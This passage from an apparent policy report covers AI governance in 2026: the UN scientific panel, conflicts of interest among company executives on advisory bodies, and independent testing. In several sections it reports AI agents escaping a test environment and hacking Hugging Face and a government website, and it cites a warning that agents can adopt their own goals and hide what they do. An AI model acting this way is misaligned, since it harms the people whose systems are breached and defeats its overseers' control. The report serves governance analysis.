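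At the end of the summit, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted credible evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The call he issued with Barbados asked states only to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX.

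Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had described the framework beforehand as a structure on which countries could build their own safety arrangements, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the US or China had made commitments.

It is also doubtful that the panel gave Guterres the idea. In a speech in Geneva on 6 July, he had listed safety first among his priorities and said that countries should align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. He spoke before the panel's presentation that morning, although its report had been public for five days. He had also pushed for global governance of AI for years. The panel gave him a better argument for something he already wanted, and in any case he can ask governments to act but cannot decide for them.

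The panel may turn out to have had more influence on a smaller issue, testing AI in local languages. It published a short paper on the value of such testing, and one of its members, Vukosi Marivate, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. At the summit, Guterres asked for help so that countries could test AI safety in their local contexts. If a donor now paid for safety tests in a language such as Haitian Creole and cited the paper, that would be far more convincing evidence that the panel's work was being used than the general call for a framework.

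#### A divided vote in the General Assembly

Within two days of the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on support for the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

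Russia presented the draft as a way to widen access to AI in developing countries. Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying the news agency TASS. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

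Governments had been working on the text before the Bridgetown summit opened, so the vote is hardly a response to it. The vote also concerns how the UN should support its AI bodies, and does not turn any of the panel's findings into a rule. The Assembly had created the panel and the dialogue without a vote only 15 months earlier. If governments now divide over supporting them, the panel may have more trouble getting attention for its 2027 report, whatever the report contains.

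### Recommendations and outcomes

In the table, a strong link means that documents or distinctive wording connect the advice to the decision. The rating does not measure how much the decision achieved.

| Advice | Later decision | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group: seven requirements for trustworthy AI (2019) | AI Act duties for high-risk systems (2024) | Strong for the content, weak for the decision to legislate |
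| EU expert group: ban mass scoring of individuals (2019) | AI Act ban on social scoring | Moderate; the idea had wide support |
| OECD: definition of an AI system (2019, revised 2023) | US law of 2021, AI Act, Council of Europe convention | Very strong; nearly identical wording |
| OECD: AI Principles (2019) | G20 AI Principles (2019) | Strong, but the result is voluntary |
| Global Partnership on AI: expert reports (from 2020) | No clear example; merged with OECD work in 2024 | None established |
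| UN advisory body: scientific panel | Created, with fewer required reports | Moderate to strong; others had the idea first |
| UN advisory body: dialogue twice a year | Created, once a year | Moderate to strong |
| UN advisory body: training network | 27 centres by November 2026 | Moderate to strong |
| UN advisory body: global fund | Still a proposal, with no named donors | Strong on paper, no final decision |
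| UN advisory body: standards exchange | Database run by standards organisations | Moderate |
| UN advisory body: AI data framework | Working group on data in general | Weak |
| UN advisory body: AI office | General office for digital technology | Moderate |
| International AI Safety Report: findings on severe risks | EU code of practice (2025) | Plausible; the same risks appear in earlier texts |
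| UN panel: safeguards lag behind capabilities (2026) | Guterres's call for a framework | He cited it, but already held the view; no government decision yet |

### Did incidents move governments more than reports?

Governments had other reasons to worry about AI in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, described the attack to the UN Security Council in September. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files.

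The timing favours this explanation over the UN panel's report as the main cause. The Geneva dialogue, held after the report but before the attack on Hugging Face, ended with general statements. The stronger calls came in September, October and November. A government moved mainly by the scientists had no obvious reason to wait until then, although even a short declaration takes weeks to negotiate, and many leaders like to make announcements during the General Assembly's high-level week.

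The content of those calls supports the same conclusion. The containment rules and incident registry in the scientists' letter are direct responses to the summer's events, as are the reporting protocols that the American task force is preparing. The UN panel is an unlikely source for those protocols because the US government had objected to the panel's membership.

Other demands are older than the incidents, though the incidents made them more urgent. Guterres had asked for common approaches to testing in early July. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora list the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 among the existing frameworks the UN could build on. Independent evaluation had been on the agenda of AI safety institutes for years.

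The companies' own warnings complicate the comparison further. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September, according to Mediafax, and Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that the world had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously. The incidents may have prompted the executives to speak, in which case part of their influence is due to the incidents.

Gill said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The release of ChatGPT, four AI summits and both scientific reports also fell in that period, so the increase cannot be credited to the summer's incidents. The 2025 figure would be a more useful comparison, because a sharp jump from 2025 to 2026 would support the view that the incidents drew leaders' attention, while a steady climb over the years would suggest that attention was growing anyway.

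On present evidence, the incidents explain why so many governments acted in the autumn of 2026 better than the reports do. The reports and earlier work on testing probably did more than the incidents did to provide the measures governments could choose from. Early drafts of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by the Bridgetown summit, could help to test this explanation. If drafts from before mid-July already contained the demands for testing and incident reports, the attack on Hugging Face may have brought in signatures without changing the text.

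## Should company executives sit on a body that judges AI risk?

Technology executives serve with presidents on the AI for Good Global Commission, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council. The UN's scientific panel also includes company employees, and the UN's *Panel Members* page lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, among others. These executives and employees know the technology well, but their companies could gain or lose a lot of money depending on what these bodies conclude.

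### Reasons to include them

Companies know a great deal about their models that they have not published. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that a panel that relies on peer-reviewed research misses the most current information, which developers hold. When the UN panel published a brief in September 2026 on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, António Guterres encouraged experts from "frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

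That is a good reason to question company staff but a weaker reason to make them members, because they can provide the same information as witnesses. The case for making chief executives members is weaker still, because they may know less about a failed safety test than the engineers who ran it.

Executives have a better claim to a seat when a body wants companies to act. A chief executive who promises to publish test results can order employees to do it, which a professor can't. Marc Benioff told Axios that the Commission would bring together "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". But Axios expected the Commission's aims to be hard to put into practice at individual companies, and so far its members have accepted no duties that would be evidence against this.

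Companies may also resist rules they had no part in writing. Even critics of the Commission's membership accept part of this argument. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), signed by civil society groups and academics, calls governments and industry "indispensable participants" and says that inclusive participation leads to more durable results. The signatories wanted seats for themselves, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

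But consulting a company does not guarantee that it will agree. France invited Google DeepMind and Meta to the G7 lunch at Évian in June 2026, and neither Google nor Meta signed the Paris Call in November. One lunch is a poor test, since the guests were not drafting the Call, but it does not support the idea that access makes companies more cooperative.

### Reasons to keep them out

Rebecca Finlay criticised the Évian summit for its image of "a table set for heads of state and tech CEOs" while everyone else looked on. She is hardly opposed to working with industry, since she runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded. But she would rather base governance on independent science that anyone can read and challenge than have leaders shape it in private.

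Her concern is partly about money. A developer may earn more if a panel decides that its models need little testing. A large developer might also profit from an alarming report that led to rules smaller rivals could not afford to follow. So executives may have a financial motive to play the risks either up or down.

Commercial interests can reach a panel through its donors as well as its members. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) investigated links between the UN panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are a reason to ask for more disclosure, but they do not prove that anyone changed a finding.

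#### Who sets the agenda?

Executives can also influence which risks a body discusses. The former OECD chief of staff who wrote in IPS Journal complained that, apart from the countries' representatives, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry at the Security Council's September meeting. Nobody spoke for civil society. The meeting focused on the technology and how to fix it, and left out jobs, inequality and AI's effects on young people's mental health.

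The executives were only part of the reason the discussion was narrow. As she acknowledges, the Council deals with peace and security, and many of its members did not want to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. Different speakers might have broadened the discussion, but not by much.

Members of the AI for Good Global Commission may have more control over their agenda. The Commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, whose *General Terms of Reference for Working Groups* (2021) allow any commissioner to propose a working group and chair it if the other members approve. If the new Commission adopts the same rule, an executive could choose a topic and then lead the group that writes about it.

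Excluding executives would not make a panel's agenda neutral. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel's focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Bengio, the best known of them, works for a university and non-profit organisations. Tucker and colleagues do not question the members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it prioritises topics.

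#### Prestige without duties

The IPS Journal article also objected that the executives at the Security Council were calling for a pause in AI development while rushing to build more powerful systems. They could present themselves to governments as responsible leaders without having to change their plans. A commission with no binding commitments offers them a similar opportunity.

Having company executives as members may also damage the AI for Good Global Commission itself. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, predicted that the commission would face scepticism or even a backlash, because polls show limited public confidence in large technology companies.

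Critics of the AI summits say organisers treat executives differently from other outsiders. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) finds that civil society and academics still have little meaningful part in the summits. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* cites Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who noted that civil society groups were excluded from the main discussions at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, although the heads of major technology companies attended.

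### How drug advisers voted

Medicine offers better evidence on whether financial ties affect expert advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a new drug. Some of these experts have done paid work for the drug's maker, known as the sponsor, or for its competitors.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to compare how members with different financial ties voted, allowing for other differences between votes.

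| Financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had no ties | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times as high | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high | Quite possibly (p = 0.48) |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high | Very unlikely (p = 0.005) |

If members without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor, these odds would mean a chance of about 60 per cent for members with ties only to the sponsor, and 83 per cent for those who sat only on its advisory boards.

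*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) also found that members who owned part of the sponsoring company, or gave paid talks only for that company, were more likely to vote in its favour. But members who received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike", and warned that simply counting them would exclude useful experts along with biased ones.

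The study cannot prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may choose advisers who already admire its drugs and who might have voted for them without being paid. A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the difference between one tie and several (1.49 versus 1.16) could be due to chance.

Two earlier studies, with much less data than Pham-Kanter's, found no statistically significant link. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of research published up to November 2024, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed.

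#### Would rival AI companies balance one another?

An AI company's employee has a closer tie to the company than most of the drug advisers had to a sponsor, because the employee's salary, and often shares, come from that one firm. The result for members who sat on a sponsor's advisory board is therefore a more relevant warning than the average for all members with ties only to the sponsor.

A panel with members from several competing companies could work when it is judging only one company. An employee of Google has no obvious reason to excuse a security failure at OpenAI, just as a drug company's rivals do not benefit when the FDA approves its product.

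But AI panels mostly judge the whole industry. When a panel considers whether every developer should submit its models to outside testing, Google, Meta and Microsoft may all prefer to avoid the expense. If so, seating an executive from each would add votes for the same interest. Pham-Kanter's results don't suggest that competition would solve this problem.

### Why the tobacco treaty keeps companies out

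Governments took a much stricter approach in the World Health Organization's (WHO) tobacco treaty. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, and in November 2008 they adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*. According to TobaccoTactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the guidelines start from the view that tobacco companies' interests can never be reconciled with public health.

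The rules apply to officials at every level of government. Officials should deal with tobacco companies only when regulating them requires it, and should do so openly. They should also refuse partnerships, voluntary agreements and offers to help write legislation, according to a summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026). A WHO handbook also includes a model policy for UN agencies.

This exclusion exists because of what the companies sell. WHO's *Tobacco Industry Interference* points out that tobacco is the only legal product that kills up to half its regular users when they use it as the manufacturer intends. Tobacco policy aims to get people to stop smoking or never start, so the companies lose customers when it succeeds.

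Most governments want people to use AI more, as long as it is safe, and developers can make money from safe models. Their interests therefore overlap, unlike those of health ministries and cigarette makers. Officials also had decades of independent research on smoking by 2008, while AI companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI.

On some questions, the conflict of interest may be almost as sharp as it is for tobacco. If a panel had to judge whether a company should stop training its most advanced model, an honest answer could cost the company billions. Governments could exclude executives from such questions and still work with them on, say, translating medical software.

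A serious drawback of copying the tobacco rules in full is that governments would have to refuse the Paris Call and the White House accord, since both are voluntary agreements with the industry. Few governments have binding rules ready to replace them. The effect of excluding tobacco companies on smoking is also hard to measure, because governments raised tobacco taxes and banned advertising in the same years.

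### What rules do the AI bodies have?

The UN panel has the clearest duty of disclosure. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and keep the information up to date. A draft circulated during the negotiations (UN, 2025) only "encourages" candidates to disclose actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest. The next draft, dated 24 June 2025, "requires" them to, and the General Assembly kept that word.

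The resolution does not specify who checks these disclosures or when members must recuse themselves. The United Nations maintains that disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial, but a Meta employee who serves in a personal capacity still works for Meta.

Governments had a chance to settle this question, but CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that member states could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, all member states meet to decide the rules on conflicts of interest. When the UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The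 resolution included no procedure for investigating the complaint.

As of July 2026, the AI panel had not published its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues, one of whom sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, describe how three other bodies handle such declarations. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with recusal rules.

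Without published declarations, members' public statements are hard to interpret. In September, reporters asked Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer has an obvious interest in calmer discussion, but Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, also asked for a less extreme debate at the same event, so her answer is not evidence of bias.

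The International AI Safety Report relies more on its chair. Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but there is no recusal rule. The 2026 edition names its industry and civil society reviewers. The chair has the final say, so company reviewers can suggest changes but have no vote on them.

The AI for Good Global Commission has published the least. Neither its overview nor its *About Us* page contains rules on disclosure, recusal or voting. Yet the Commission plans to examine how people work with AI agents, which Benioff's company sells. The signatories of the civil society letter also asked the ITU to explain how the Commission's role differs from those of the UN panel and the Global Dialogue.

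| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | AI for Good Global Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Compulsory, but declarations were unpublished in July 2026 | A general principle of transparency | No published rule |
| Recusal | No rule in the resolution | No rule in the 2024 procedures | No published rule |
| Role of company staff | Full members, with no more than two from the same organisation | Named reviewers of drafts | Full members and one co-chair |
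| Final say over the text | The 40 members | The chair | The commissioners |

### Four roles for a company

A company can contribute to a body without controlling its conclusions. It can give evidence, review drafts, help write the text or vote on it, and each role needs different safeguards.

#### Giving evidence

Even the tobacco guidelines leave room for companies to answer a regulator's questions. But companies may share only the information that favours them. At FDA committee meetings, members of the public can speak before the vote, and the systematic review found that speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

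A company can influence a panel without having an executive on it. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel criticises developers for testing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them when it describes what AI can do. Panels should therefore say when evidence comes from a company and look for an independent source.

Evidence from the United States suggests that rules can reduce conflicts of interest more easily among committee members than among the public speakers who address them. Several studies in the review found fewer members with conflicts after Congress tightened the law in 2007, but no similar fall among speakers.

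#### Reviewing drafts

Company reviewers can correct a panel that has misunderstood how a model works. They may also press the authors to soften a finding, or learn about a damaging one before the public does.

A body can limit company pressure to soften its reports by publishing every review comment with the authors' reply, as the IPCC does. Readers can then see whether a company asked for a correction or only for softer wording. The IPCC has done this for a long time, which shows that it is practical, but not that it stops reviewers from making such requests.

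#### Writing the text

Writers have more influence than reviewers because they decide what to leave out, and reviewers can comment only on what is in the draft. The ozone treaty managed the risk of giving companies this influence by having company engineers on its technical panels advise on substitutes while governments set the limits.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faced a harder case when it assessed OpenAI's security failure. OpenAI had no employee on the panel, but some of its rivals did, as did Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. The resolution did not require any of these members to stand aside. Still, the panel's brief made a criticism that applies to the rivals as well. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they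 do.

Civil society members, whom many critics would add to balance company writers, can also have conflicts of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review, and the representatives often did not disclose the connection at the meeting.

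AI bodies could easily repeat this mistake. The Global Network Initiative, which signed the letter asking for civil society seats on the Commission, has technology companies among its members. It may still have useful contributions to make, but it should have to answer the same questions about funding as an executive.

#### Voting

Pham-Kanter's study is most relevant to voting, and it suggests that disclosure is not enough. Members had reported the interests she studied to the FDA, and members with ties only to the sponsor still voted in the sponsor's favor more often.

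Recusal is a stronger safeguard, because a member who does not vote cannot tip the result. US government rules bar committee members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But exceptions weaken the rule. The FDA has often let conflicted members take part if it considered their interest too small to matter or their expertise too valuable to lose, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. Kanter and Mankowitz add that the agency grants one type of permission, for ties that might merely look like bias, at 27 per cent of meetings and has never published these permissions.

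Recusal should also cover the discussion before the vote. The FDA considers what members say in meetings to be their main contribution, so an executive who argues a position and then abstains may already have had most of their influence. Executives could answer the other members' questions and then leave the room.

The UN panel could adopt such a rule without much difficulty. If its members from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce recused themselves from a finding about frontier developers, 36 members could still make it. The AI for Good Global Commission would have more trouble, because 27 of its 44 founding members come from business.

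## Can an advisory body keep up with AI and see inside the companies?

An expert panel needs months to turn evidence into a report, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. Most panels also have no power to make a company disclose information. These two limits need different remedies, because a panel that publishes more often still cannot see what companies keep private, and access to a company's files is of little use if the report comes out a year later.

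### How far does AI move while a panel writes?

The UN panel published its first report in July 2026, just under four months after its first meeting. The panel reported that the best AI score on a test called Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

(45 − 8) ÷ 16 = 2.3 percentage points a month

2.3 × 4 = about 9 percentage points

If the members had stopped collecting evidence at their first meeting, their figure would have been about nine points too low at publication. The real gap was probably smaller, because they could add new results while they wrote.

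The wait for the next report matters more, because officials keep using the old one in the meantime. The two full editions of the International AI Safety Report came out about a year apart, and at the same pace scores would rise another 28 points in that time. Scores on FrontierMath, the mathematics test, rose even faster. A body that took as long as the IPCC, whose cycles last five to seven years, would be describing models that were no longer in use.

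The table applies the rate of 2.3 points a month to three possible publishing schedules. The drafting times for the two faster schedules are assumptions.

| Schedule | Drafting time | Age of a finding just before its replacement | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report | 4 months | 16 months | 37 |
| Update every six months | 1 month | 7 months | 16 |
| Brief every three months | 1 month | 4 months | 9 |

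Exam scores jump when a strong new model comes out and level off as they approach 100 per cent, so they don't rise in a straight line. They are also a poor measure of danger. Many findings go out of date slowly. For example, the UN panel's point that companies largely design their own safety tests could stay true for years, however many new models they release.

### Can panels publish faster?

Short updates work best for findings that consist mainly of a number or a new event. The International AI Safety Report has published some between its full editions. Completely revising the report every few months would be much harder, because, as Bommasani notes, the first full report took 96 experts and a dedicated staff many months. Updates also leave less time for review. The UN panel made mistakes in a summary written in about three months, and a team with four weeks would probably make more.

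A thematic brief covers one subject and can follow events more closely. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents carried it out. But the panel could write about the attack only because the companies had disclosed it.

Panels could also publish forecasts with stated probabilities. These would stay useful for longer than descriptions of current models, since a description written in June will be out of date by the following spring. A panel might give a 70 per cent chance that the best score on a hacking test will pass a certain level within a year. Officials could prepare for this, and after a few years anyone could check whether about 70 per cent of the forecasts given that probability had come true.

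Forecasting harm is much harder. Disasters are rare, so a panel would have few chances to check its estimates. Experts also disagree most about extreme risks. Bommasani mentions the criticism that IPCC authors concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and may play down extreme possibilities. An AI panel could avoid the same problem by publishing the range of its members' estimates as well as the average.

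#### Asking a conference to settle disputes

Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS, the AI research conference, addresses another cause of delay. He distinguishes producing evidence, summarising it, and agreeing on what it means. Researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to the 2025 conference, and he thinks the International AI Safety Report summarises research well. But when he wrote, before the UN panel existed, he could find no established way for AI scientists to reach consensus on policy questions.

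He suggests some cheap trials. A standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the December conference. For one year, NeurIPS could also invite papers that try to resolve disagreements, for instance by surveying researchers or analysing why studies conflict. It could hold a public debate on a disputed question and survey researchers before and after the conference to find out how much they agree.

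An advisory body could address which tests to trust. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what those tools are. It could also address which models a law should cover. An executive order under President Biden applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, while others consider computing power a poor guide to risk or would use it only alongside other measures.

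Bommasani expects two objections. Some researchers will say that policy is none of NeurIPS's business. He replies that the conference already accepts policy papers and that its reviewers already help decide which evidence is credible. Others will say that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before they reached a consensus, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them.

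His replies are convincing for technical questions, such as how reliable a test is, but would be less so for a question like whether governments should slow AI development, which he leaves out. The proposal would not by itself produce faster reports, since the group would present its conclusions every December and the panels already report yearly. It could still save the panels time, because if researchers had already agreed on which tests to trust, a panel could update a finding by adding the latest scores.

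### What published work leaves out

A panel that relies on published work cannot examine a model before its release, even if the developer's staff already use it. It learns of an accident inside a company only after someone discloses it. It can read the safety results a company chose to publish, but cannot know whether unpublished tests went badly.

The incidents of summer 2026 involved all three problems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no outsider was watching. OpenAI and Anthropic then told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). A panel without such contact with the companies would have learned of the incidents only when the public did.

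The companies must report such incidents to the Commission. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in Lisbon in November that even the Commission had learned of some from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so outsiders also need to know how closely developers monitor their own systems.

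Companies sometimes let in outside reviewers. In September, Anthropic promised to give an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI "wide-ranging access", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An advisory panel can use whatever the reviewers publish, but a company that grants access voluntarily can choose the reviewer and withdraw the offer.

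### What government testers could tell a panel

Government testing institutes are the most obvious source of independent evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the institutes of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

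Members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. The February test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third covered AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

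The institutes ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The results can therefore help a panel decide how far to trust a kind of test, but are less useful for judging how dangerous a particular model is. The network's first guidance has a similar purpose, and covers how evaluators should choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, record what happened and make their results comparable. A panel could use it to judge whether two published scores measure the same thing.

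Finlay wants to link the institutes with the UN panel so they can decide together what to measure and how. The UN panel's rules already allow it to consult outside experts, so the institutes could brief its members without a new mandate. The Paris Call promised a public repository of test results, which would give every panel another source if the signatories build it.

The institutes would still have to withhold some information. In an article that the AI Security Institute summarises, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while keeping sensitive details secret. Publishing the questions from a biological weapons test, for example, could help someone build a weapon or let developers train a model to pass. A panel could receive the institute's conclusion and an explanation of its method. Readers would have to trust the institute about the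 details it withheld, which may be harder for countries outside the network.

### The American block on British tests

A testing institute can lose its access even when it has expertise and has worked with the developers for years. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates the leading models. In September 2026, the FT reported that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1 to test before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who called this a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

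Anthropic had given AISI no explanation, and at first the decision looked like the company's own. Bloomberg then reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities considered them secure. A British law requiring companies to submit models might not have solved the problem, because the developers would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

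The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes the original instruction as a request to the developers, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a policy that required White House approval. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day and said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

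The EU had a similar experience in June. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but an American export control directive ended that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

These cases show that a panel needs more than companies' goodwill. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government had arranged to evaluate models itself before release. It could therefore see a model while its allies waited. An international panel that relied on AISI for unpublished evidence would have lost some of it in September because of a decision that neither the panel nor AISI had a say in.

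### The European Union's scientific panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has a formal way to get information that companies have not published. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. Unlike the UN, the Commission publishes panel members' declarations of interest.

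The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can send it a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the experts can do this if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which would put extra duties on its developer. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models after considering factors such as their number of users.

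#### What happens after an alert

The procedure is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. At least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled, must support the alert. It has to describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. The office can ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
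3. The office must either launch measures or close the alert. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk, after informing the board that represents the member states.
4. If the office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

Under the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the experts can force it to decide whether to act, but not to act. That is still more power than the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report has. The arrangement resembles the review clause in the ozone treaty, except that the experts choose when the process starts.

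The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. At least a third of the panel's members must agree, and the AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the member in charge of the task and two colleagues may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. Yoshua Bengio sits on this panel and leads the two international reports, but he could not use the panel's confidential documents in either report.

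#### Has the panel issued an alert?

The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. That does not prove there has been none, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not specifically mention publishing alerts.

The panel started too late to do most of the job the Commission first planned for it. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the AI Office gained full investigative powers, according to Bertuzzi (2025), who covers EU technology policy for the news service MLex. Applications closed that September, but the Commission did not appoint the experts until the following June, only two months before those powers took effect. Until then nobody could send an alert, so the two-week deadline for alerts had no effect.

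The experts may have influenced the Commission without issuing an alert. On 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting on AI models escaping control and on AI systems that help improve themselves. The AI Office followed their advice when it sent companies questions about security, outside testing and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe.

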